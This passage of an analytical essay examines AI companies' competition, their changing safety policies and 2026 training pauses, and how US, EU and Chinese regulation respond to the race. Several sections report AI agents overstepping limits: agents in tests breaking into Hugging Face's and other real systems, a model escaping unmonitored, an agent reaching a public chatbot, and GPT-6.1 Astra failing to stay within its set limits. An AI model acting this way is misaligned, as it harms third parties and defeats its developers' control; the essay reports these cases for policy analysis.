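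OpenAI listed the clause among the main changes when it announced the new version, and Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled it out. Competition is explicitly a factor here, since a rival's behaviour triggers the clause.

The conditions limit how far safeguards could fall. If OpenAI worked at a safety level of 0.8, on Armstrong and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, and a careless rival released a similar model at 0.3, OpenAI could drop to just above 0.3. If a second company had the same rule, the two could not push each other down, because neither may drop below the other. The downward spiral in Armstrong and colleagues' model requires teams that are willing to undercut each other. But the safety level of the least careful developer in the world would still set the limit for both companies.

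OpenAI reasons that its safeguards reduce the danger less once a dangerous model is available elsewhere. This is a good argument about misuse, since a criminal needs only one model that will help, but a poor one about loss of control, since every badly aligned system adds its own danger.

Anthropic's rules have moved in the same direction. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause training if its models became too capable for its existing safety measures. The third version, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge and relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

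Under a rule like Anthropic's, a company holds back when it is comfortably ahead and keeps going when the race is close. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, close races are the dangerous ones. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a simulated AI race, where players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. The defence of Anthropic's rule is that a company without a lead achieves little by stopping while its rivals carry on. Gan's figures suggest that stopping alone achieves something, though much less than a rule for all companies would.

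### Computing power, testing time and paperwork

OpenAI's best-known unkept promise dates from July 2023, when it set up a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. It said the team would get 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be spent over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received anything near its share and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products".

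His complaint supports only part of the critics' case. Products and research use the same chips, so a popular product can crowd out safety work even at a company with no rivals. Sutskever had also taken part in the board's brief removal of Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and the team may have lost influence because of it. The promise covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which became a smaller share of the total as the company bought more, so it is hard to argue that competition left OpenAI unable to keep it.

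Competition is more clearly linked to shorter testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Its sources blamed the pressure to stay ahead of rivals. The Decoder noted that OpenAI published its new framework shortly after these reports.

OpenAI gives a technical explanation in the framework. New methods let it improve a model with less training than before, so it releases models more often and wants tests that can keep up. It runs automated tests on every model the framework covers, and adds longer studies, such as laboratory trials or examinations by outside experts, when its Safety Advisory Group asks for them. This group of company leaders can also recommend releasing a model without these studies. Both explanations may be true, because the new methods made frequent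 releases possible and rivals' releases made them attractive.

Companies have released some models before their safety reports, or without one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its model card, a summary of tests and limits, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April with no separate safety report and told TechCrunch that the model was not at the frontier. Neither company mentioned competitors. Competition probably had some influence, because a company gains very little by releasing a model a few weeks before its safety report unless it expects a competitor to release one first. This is an inference from the companies' likely motives.

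OpenAI also stopped tracking how well its models can persuade people. It said that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It left persuasion to its usage policies and other measures. OpenAI later included harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document for meeting particular regulatory obligations. There is no sign that a rival prompted either decision.

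In August 2026 OpenAI reportedly dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups. The source, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), is a machine-written summary, so the account needs confirmation. The summary mentions concern about weaker oversight as OpenAI prepared to go public, but a company can face commercial pressure from investors without being in a race to AGI.

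### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all stopped or delayed some of their work, which suggests that competition leaves companies some room for caution. Most of these decisions came after July, when OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face's systems. The table below refers to two stages of training. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, a model learns from a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, which follows, it learns by trial and reward.

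| Company | What it stopped or delayed | How long | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, August** | Reinforcement learning for models near release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the former; the large run until 28 August | The July break-in, and signs that a new model had reached the Critical level |
| **OpenAI, September** | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | From about 25 September; end date unclear | Further security incidents |
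| **OpenAI, autumn** | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Still held back on 18 November | In internal tests it did not reliably stay within the limits set for it |
| **Anthropic, August** | Outside cybersecurity tests, and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Its models had broken into real systems during tests |
| **Anthropic, November** | Pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January | A higher safety standard; no incident |
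| **Meta, by September** | A model in its Muse series | Unclear | Safety and security concerns |

OpenAI's August pause is the best test of its written rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Its framework required it to halt development until it had specified safeguards for that level. OpenAI paused some of the work and began to rewrite the framework, most of which dated to 2023. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model Critical, the company's first at that level, and said that this required stronger safeguards. Selected customers began to receive the model two days later. The rule slowed the company for some weeks, but OpenAI was writing the standard while the model that had to meet it was waiting, and nobody else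 had to approve it.

OpenAI now requires new monitoring for its most capable training runs, which adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power a run needs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped in July, though it could have. This fits Trout's argument that companies neglect precautions against rare disasters while nobody can see the benefit, but it also shows that an accident can lead a company to adopt such precautions quickly, even during a race.

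The September pause was broader. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, links it to a series of security incidents, including one in which an AI agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI still listed pauses in internal training and the holding back of GPT-6.1 Astra among the ways it was slowing down. It also described new "safety cases" and said it now wanted stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. By 30 November it was describing the September pause as having weakened its competitive position, and said it had paused without knowing whether other laboratories kept comparable standards.

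It is hard to show that a rival gained from OpenAI's pause. Artificial Analysis, a firm that scores models on general ability, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a 58 in late September and OpenAI's Astra a 53 earlier that month. But Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, a few days before OpenAI announced its pause, so the pause cannot explain that lead. If the pause set OpenAI back, the effect would show up in later models. OpenAI also kept selling models. On 5 November it released another Critical-rated model to a small group of vetted customers, as CNA reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The model is built to find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI presented it as a tool for defenders.

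Anthropic's first pause, in August, overlapped with OpenAI's, so neither company lost much ground to the other. Both had just discovered that their own models had attacked real systems. These pauses are weak evidence that a company will accept a competitive disadvantage for the sake of safety. A developer whose models escape from tests also has selfish reasons to stop, including protecting its own networks and its standing with customers and officials.

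Anthropic's November delay is stronger evidence because no accident forced it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company raised the standard it must meet before it trains its next generation of models. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It also built restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

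Amodei called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. The delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over Chinese models. That is consistent with Anthropic's February rule, under which it pauses only if it has a lead to use up. Whether a company would accept the same delay with a rival six weeks behind it remains untested.

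Meta's delay is the least documented. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, mentioned it in mid-September while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together.

### Can a careful company raise its rivals' standards?

Anthropic responds to the charge that it fuels the race by saying that it started a race to the top. Amodei uses the phrase to mean that one company shows careful methods can succeed commercially, and others copy them to keep up. He told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his co-founders left OpenAI because they felt its leadership was not taking safety seriously, and he called the years since then "almost a side-by-side experiment". As one example of Anthropic's commitment, he cited its early investment in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model and why it acts as it does.

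Amodei has also explained how rivals come to copy Anthropic's practices. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of them because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks each one who accepts to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done this. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi likes this mechanism but sees a flaw in it, because people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so rivals may get a false impression of what recruits care about.

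AI companies have copied some of each other's safety practices. In footnotes to the framework that contains the rival clause, OpenAI writes that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's updated policy, and that Meta's safety framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. A second case followed Amodei's September essay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that Anthropic would let outside evaluators examine its safety practices permanently, and Altman promised within days that OpenAI would match this.

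The companies might have adopted some of these measures anyway, since governments and researchers were pressing all of them for similar things. The practices that spread also do little to slow development. Reports and visits from evaluators take staff time, but a company can accommodate both while its models keep training. The pledge to stop training was the part of Anthropic's original policy that could have slowed it down most, and Anthropic has since dropped it.

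thezvi makes a further objection. Anthropic must build very capable models to be worth copying, so it races towards superintelligence while it races to the top, and it draws others into both. That is a bad bargain for anyone who thinks, as he does, that even Anthropic's best practices fall far short of what superintelligence would require. He adds that a company can set an example from second place, and he takes Amodei to admit this. The race to the top would then justify Anthropic's presence near the front of the field but give it no reason to lead.

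### What experts expected from competition

In late 2025, while companies were changing their rules, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts which dangers from AI worried them (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study had three rounds and covered 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems.

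The experts rated the severity of each risk from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Assuming that nobody took new measures, competitive dynamics averaged 3.49 over the five years to late 2030, tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest average. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from competition at 16.6 per cent (confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6). A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

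When the experts then assumed that organisations and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the chance they gave for competition fell by more than half, to about 7 per cent. For dangerous capabilities it fell by a little under half, from 21.5 to 12 per cent. The panel may therefore have thought competition was easier to control than the capabilities themselves. Saeri and colleagues caution that they cannot tell whether experts thought a risk easy to reduce, knew that work on it had started, or had more room to lower a high number. They also described the efforts so briefly that different experts may have imagined different policies.

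The percentages are averages of personal beliefs, and Saeri and colleagues do not present them as measured frequencies. Experts rated the severity only of risks in their own field. When the whole panel was asked to choose three main worries each from the full list, competition was not among the five most common choices. The ratings are also poor evidence of what companies had already done, because the experts were predicting harm and did so before the pauses of 2026.

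For nearly every risk, the experts held the developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and regulators, most responsible for dealing with it. They rated users and the wider public as the most vulnerable. This mismatch bears directly on the companies' incentives, and Gan's model contains a simpler version of it.

### Calls to slow everyone down

In the summer of 2026, people inside the companies began to ask for limits that no single company could set. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* and Axios' report on the employees' petition both came out in July. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: outside evaluators working within the companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation among governments. Anthropic would take the first step on its own.

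Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Zuckerberg disagreed. Such support does not oblige a company to slow down, since a chief executive can sincerely endorse a common pace and still race until one exists. Fudenberg and Koh took Amodei's essay as the starting point for their model of pacing.

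Amodei notes that his support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture, meaning that a company wants rules because they would protect it. The suspicion is reasonable, because if everyone slows down at once, the leading companies stay ahead, and large companies can pay for audits and evaluators more easily than start-ups can. A leading company might also welcome a break from having to keep buying chips to compete.

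Amodei has asked for regulatory powers that an incumbent would not obviously want. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out principles for legislation, which Mathur summarises as five: compulsory risk assessments, independent testing and audits, employee-like access for evaluators, limits on AI that improves AI, and measures to control the pace of development. Regulators could stop a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it commercially. Anthropic would be among the first companies to face such a decision. But a firm can support a rule that burdens it if the rule burdens its rivals more, so the proposals do not settle the question of motive. It is easier to judge them by whether they would bind Anthropic and whether smaller companies could afford to comply.

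OpenAI's proposals put more weight on shared standards. In September, the company's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reports, and for national and international standards that fit together, with the United States in the lead. On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if it became far more capable than people can understand, so society should decide how far superintelligence may surpass human intelligence. Under their proposal, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models crossed an agreed threshold.

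Altman and Brockman expect shared standards to let companies keep building more capable models without putting those that take more precautions at a disadvantage. They want to preserve commercial competition, which they credit with giving people choice and preventing a concentration of power. Amodei wants a law that would both remove the disadvantage and control the speed of development. InfoCom reports that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the thresholds and what governments would do.

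By the start of December 2026, the companies had taken only the steps that one company can take alone. OpenAI had paused training and held back a model, and Anthropic had postponed a model and moved staff to safety work. Anthropic had promised access to evaluators, and OpenAI had later made the same promise. The common pace and the thresholds were still proposals.

OpenAI's thresholds would also need a measure that rivals can trust. OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published the history of its own scores to help create a common measure, but it calculated them with internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.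 Laboratories could therefore still hide advances, as Fudenberg and Koh warn.

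## Does the race between countries weaken outside scrutiny?

A shared limit on AI development can work only if people outside the companies can check what the companies are doing. Scrutiny means examination by such outsiders, who include regulators, auditors, researchers, courts, legislators and the press. Critics argue that a race between countries reduces it in three ways:

- Officials and companies oppose rules because the rules would help a rival. The legal scholar Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that an extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could achieve.
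- Developers become more secretive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racers hide research ideas so that competitors cannot copy them, and the public then lacks the information it needs to hold them to account.
- Lawmakers run out of time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that democracies need long deliberation to make good laws, and that nobody can speed this up at will.

### Would rules help China?

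Supporters of speed have a serious argument against rules that bind American developers but not Chinese ones. If the American lead over China is six months, a rule that delays each American model by three months halves it. Some American customers may also switch to Chinese open models, which no American regulator has examined. In a post quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

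Abiri replies that this reasoning assumes that a lead lasts, that rules slow developers down, and that a country becomes safer by racing without safeguards. He disputes the first assumption by citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. This is a good reason not to give up rules permanently in exchange for a temporary lead. But Amodei still put Chinese models six to twelve months behind in late 2026, and if that lag persists, the United States keeps its lead.

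Abiri disputes the second assumption with research on environmental rules, including a review that found they generally had small effects on competitiveness. This research is a reasonable guide to the effects of a law that makes companies publish their safety plans, which takes a few employees, but a poor guide to the effects of a law that lets a regulator stop a training run.

A Harvard economist argued in Business Standard in August 2026 that regulators will make mistakes, but governments can correct a bad rule and may be unable to undo a disaster. People who fear a Chinese victory can make the same argument about losing the race, since nobody could vote out a dictatorship with a decisive strategic advantage. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which irreversible outcome is more likely, and a rule matters only as far as it changes those odds.

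### Companies that cite China

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the coming AI plan, warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the document, with at least one in every policy proposal. OpenAI wanted to train its models on copyrighted material, and argued that the race would be effectively over if Chinese developers could use any data while American companies could not rely on fair use, an exception in copyright law. It also cited rivalry with China as a reason to build data centers faster and use more AI in government. Because OpenAI made this argument for every proposal, the argument is not much help in judging which rules would really benefit a rival.

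OpenAI complained that US state laws could "undermine" national security, and Google asked Congress to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment. But Anthropic and OpenAI also wanted federal agencies to assess powerful models for national-security risks, so companies have used the rivalry between countries to ask for some kinds of scrutiny too.

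Technology executives invoked competition with China before today's chatbots existed. When the Senate questioned Zuckerberg in 2018 about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had misused Facebook users' data, he warned that the United States would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. Transformer also cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in public money so that OpenAI could compete with it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

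In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anybody used them for something risky. The record does not show that the warning about China persuaded him.

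The AI Now Institute, a research group, points out in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* that Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential," but fifteen months later he was lobbying against a minor safety provision. Its *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race story a critical asset for American AI companies because it wins them support from their own government and possibly from others.

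Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim develop this argument in *When the chips are down* (April 2026), the study behind the Transformer article. They describe technology companies and investors as power brokers who supply Washington with expertise, officials and money. Under President Biden, the influential circle included Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief, the research centers CSET and RAND, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to Anthropic. Many in government came to believe AGI was near, and the administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Under President Trump, the circle formed around Andreessen Horowitz, the AI company Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel. Several of Trump's advisers doubt AGI is near, and they want the whole world to use American chips and software.

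Both circles say that America must beat China, but they support opposite policies on chips. Belief in a race does not determine policy by itself, and much depends on who explains to officials what winning means. The evidence of influence consists largely of jobs, contracts and donations, such as the $1 million that Altman and several technology companies each gave to Trump's inauguration fund. This evidence shows access and motive, but not what officials would have decided without the lobbying. Transformer also acknowledges that some advocates are sincere, and discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, which now has a new name.

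### What Washington did

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended the decision by pointing to a strong new model from DeepSeek and said Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

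In its July 2025 plan, the White House told agencies to remove rules that hinder AI and to keep federal AI money away from states with burdensome ones. It also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, to review investigations begun under Biden in case they held back innovation. But it also called for more scrutiny of national-security risks, through federal testing of advanced models.

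The government's AI Safety Institute changed in the same direction. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it towards security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The department also told the center to assess foreign models and resist foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome. Testing continued under voluntary agreements with developers. Rendall and colleagues also mention that the government lost AI staff in early 2025, including people who worked on safety. Those cuts targeted probationary employees across the government, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a race.

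The long effort to override state AI laws, which lawyers call preemption, is the clearest test of whether the race weakens outside scrutiny. The list below draws on two November 2026 articles in Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* and *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, and on headlines in Transformer.

| Date | Attempt to override state laws | Result by the end of November 2026 |
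|---|---|---|
| **May to July 2025** | A ten-year ban on state AI regulation, in the House's budget bill | The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it |
| **Late 2025** | A second attempt in Congress | Failed |
| **December 2025** | An executive order that set up a task force to sue states and withheld some broadband money from those with "onerous" laws | No court ruling that settles the matter |
| **March 2026** | A White House request for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No statute |
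| **July 2026** | An FTC proposal to declare that federal rules already override some state laws | Still a proposal |
| **July 2026** | The FRONTIER Act, a bill from members of both parties | Under revision to let stronger state laws stand |

Supporters of the ten-year ban had warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. Even Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed it under the heading "Winning the AI Race", voted to remove it. Pressure from the executive branch may have had more effect. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker one. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law lacked many of the old one's safety and testing requirements.

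The industry also argues for a national standard on grounds that do not depend on China. Its trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an example of conflicting requirements from Matt Schruers, who runs the group. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may keep to do it. This is a real difficulty for any company with customers in 50 states. CCIA's claim that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 is much weaker, because it rests on the group's own assumptions about productivity.

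A single standard could be strict or lenient. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which outsiders rely on to learn what a developer is doing. An early draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". In November the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed a minimum standard instead, which would let stricter state laws stand.

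Trump's objection to AI rules is not only about competition with China. According to Axios, after Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He would presumably hold that view even if no other country were building AI.

### Rules that passed anyway

California passed a lighter law, SB 53, a year after Newsom's veto. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who disclose dangers. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Transformer reported in December 2025 that Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to replace the RAISE Act's entire text with that of California's law.

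Companies have started to accept such laws. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, OpenAI and Anthropic both backed Illinois's SB 315 in May 2026. Chris Lehane of OpenAI calls the approach "reverse federalism", in which states lead by passing similar laws. This suggests that companies dislike inconsistent rules more than rules as such. The laws are also fairly easy to obey, since the leading developers already published safety frameworks. None of them limits how fast a company may develop AI, which supports the historian Ferguson's (2026) claim in June that neither the race between companies nor the one between superpowers was "in any meaningful sense regulated".

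The European Union has gone further. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. But an amending law in July postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. Abiri treats competitiveness as a growing influence on European policy and cites the Commission's wish to make Europe a global leader in AI. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late, so the race explains at most part of the delay.

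China also regulates AI, which complicates the claim that regulation elsewhere gives it an advantage. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to undergo security assessments, file their algorithms with regulators, and ensure that content respects "core socialist values". New rules on humanlike AI took effect in July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would switch off some custom agents because of them. Beijing has also loosened rules to help its companies. Abiri notes that the final 2023 measures dropped a draft requirement for licences before release and an unrealistic demand that output be true. He concedes that evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial, since it deliberates in private. China's regulators examine companies closely, but largely to control what people can read, and the country has no free press or independent courts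 to examine the regulators.

### Secrecy and lost time

A race gives developers a legitimate reason for secrecy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach only level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of security, while level 5 would stop spies from the best-resourced states. Measures that would improve security, such as vetting staff and publishing less research, also keep out independent researchers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China took a similar precaution by telling its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States.

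Rendall and colleagues do not yet see secrecy and technology controls on the level of the nuclear arms race. AI companies sell their products to the public, so anyone can test a released model. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test, which outsiders could not see. Even if companies keep secrets from rivals, regulators can inspect them and keep the details confidential, as bank supervisors do. Journalists and academics would still depend on what the company or the regulator chose to release.

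Governments can add to the secrecy when they review models themselves. Parekh, in *US AI Political Football Wars slow down US vs China*, cites reports that in 2026 the Trump administration was restricting access to new models, including one from Anthropic, on security grounds. The industry replied that these case-by-case delays would cede ground to China. The administration slowed some American companies even though it constantly talked about winning the race. Parekh objects that it did so without consistent rules, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge its decisions.

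Rivalry can also discourage people from speaking out. In 2026, conservatives accused Senator Bernie Sanders of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials after he appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation. Transformer reports a similar effect in China. A participant at a Shanghai conference said the American plan's language about global dominance made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China. These are only two episodes, and nobody has measured how many people stay silent.

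The shortage of time is easier to see. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the law takes effect about 18 months later, as long as the whole racing period in Gan's scenario. Legislation would be slow even without a race, but companies in a race build more new models in the meantime. Supporters of preemption also tried to save time by attaching it to large bills that Congress had to pass for other reasons, which would have left little room for debate about AI. The Senate's 99-to-1 vote shows that this tactic can fail.

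### Do incidents matter more than rivalry?

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, former Treasury official Connor Martin says he believes that events changed the public mood in 2026. Martin gives most weight to the break-in at Hugging Face, but also cites a report on attempts to use Anthropic's models for bioweapons research and a growing number of warnings from scientists. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in. Later that month an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency, which the White House had told to go easier on AI, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

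Some of the scrutiny had causes other than accidents. Axios reported that the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. California's law and the Senate's vote against the ten-year ban both date from 2025. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of midterm voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies.

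Rivalry with China can itself lead to investigations. Lau and colleagues also describe a scandal in November over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Members of both parties asked for investigations and tighter export controls. In cases like this, legislators want to examine a company because they fear a rival, though they are looking for leaks rather than unsafe models.

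Incidents led to new inquiries within weeks, but rivalry seems to have had more influence on what the government did next. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law limiting how companies train advanced AI, and a company can keep training its models while it answers a subpoena. Martin adds that companies face strong commercial pressure not to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and one projection put AI investment at up to 2.5 per cent of American GDP in 2027. Legislators would hesitate to interrupt spending on that scale even if they were not concerned about China.

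Outsiders can scrutinize an incident only if they hear about it. Hugging Face announced the July break-in four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. If agents escaped controls inside their developer's network, there might be no outside victim to report it. A duty to report incidents is therefore especially important when companies have reasons to keep quiet. Incident reporting is one of the three areas in which the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from acting.

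### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, two weeks after rejecting new guardrails, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, each company is to have internal safety controls, a board committee to oversee them, and an external auditor. Trump said he would name somebody to oversee the arrangement. Days later he put Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

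The arrangement resembles American law on the accounts of listed companies, which also requires internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor. But under that law, executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison, and a public board inspects the audit firms. The Accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke its promises would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a false public claim about an audit might have legal consequences, depending on the claim and the agency's willingness to act.

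The signatories accepted some scrutiny in principle, although Trump promised on the same day never to "stifle" AI. Good audits could reveal problems that companies now keep to themselves. But an auditor has a reason to be lenient when the company it audits chooses and pays it. In accounting, Congress passed a stricter law in 2002 only after a series of scandals.

### Do safety rules protect the largest companies?

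Other critics worry that scrutiny itself could help the leading companies. Many compliance costs are the same for every company. A yearly audit that cost $10 million would take 0.05 per cent of revenue at a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, but 20 per cent at one with $50 million. Schruers warns that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for small businesses and could lead some services to leave certain states. Under a licensing system, an established company could also lobby the licensing agency to keep newcomers out.

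Legislators have tried to address this worry by exempting small developers. The FRONTIER Act would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the heavier duties in California's law apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These thresholds protect start-ups that build ordinary products, but they give less help to a start-up that wants to compete at the frontier, because it would cross the computing threshold long before it earned much money.

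Large companies also speak on behalf of small ones when it suits them. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that Altman invoked small businesses when he presented lightly regulated AI as an expression of American values. The study calls this contradictory, because the biggest technology companies buy AI start-ups or hire away their founders. The cost to small companies may still be real, but legislators have good reason to ask those companies about it directly.

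Racing can also entrench the largest companies. A government that wants to win buys from whoever is ahead, and Transformer reports that Palantir secured military contracts worth up to $10 billion. A government that relies on two or three companies for its defence will find it hard to fine them or stop their work. Having fewer competitors may still help safety, since it lowers the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model.

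## Is China racing the United States to AGI?

People who oppose safety rules because they think China would win the race assume that China is racing to AGI. If they are wrong, their argument is much weaker, and they may also be giving Beijing a reason to start racing. Chinese government plans up to 2026 concentrate on spreading AI through the economy and mention AGI rarely and cautiously. But several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, and the state pays for some of what they would need. Overall, China seems to be competing hard in AI without racing to AGI.

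### Harm from talk alone

Talk of a race can do damage even if nobody is racing. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) was among the first papers to separate the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race. Describing AI as a contest that only one side can win makes it harder to discuss safety calmly and easier to see another country as an enemy. An actual race adds pressure to cut corners on safety and governance, whoever wins, and a victory would bring dangers of its own. Paul Scharre, of the Washington think tank CNAS, warned in *Killer Apps* (2019), a *Foreign Affairs* essay, that the story of an AI arms race misjudges the risks of AI and creates new ones.

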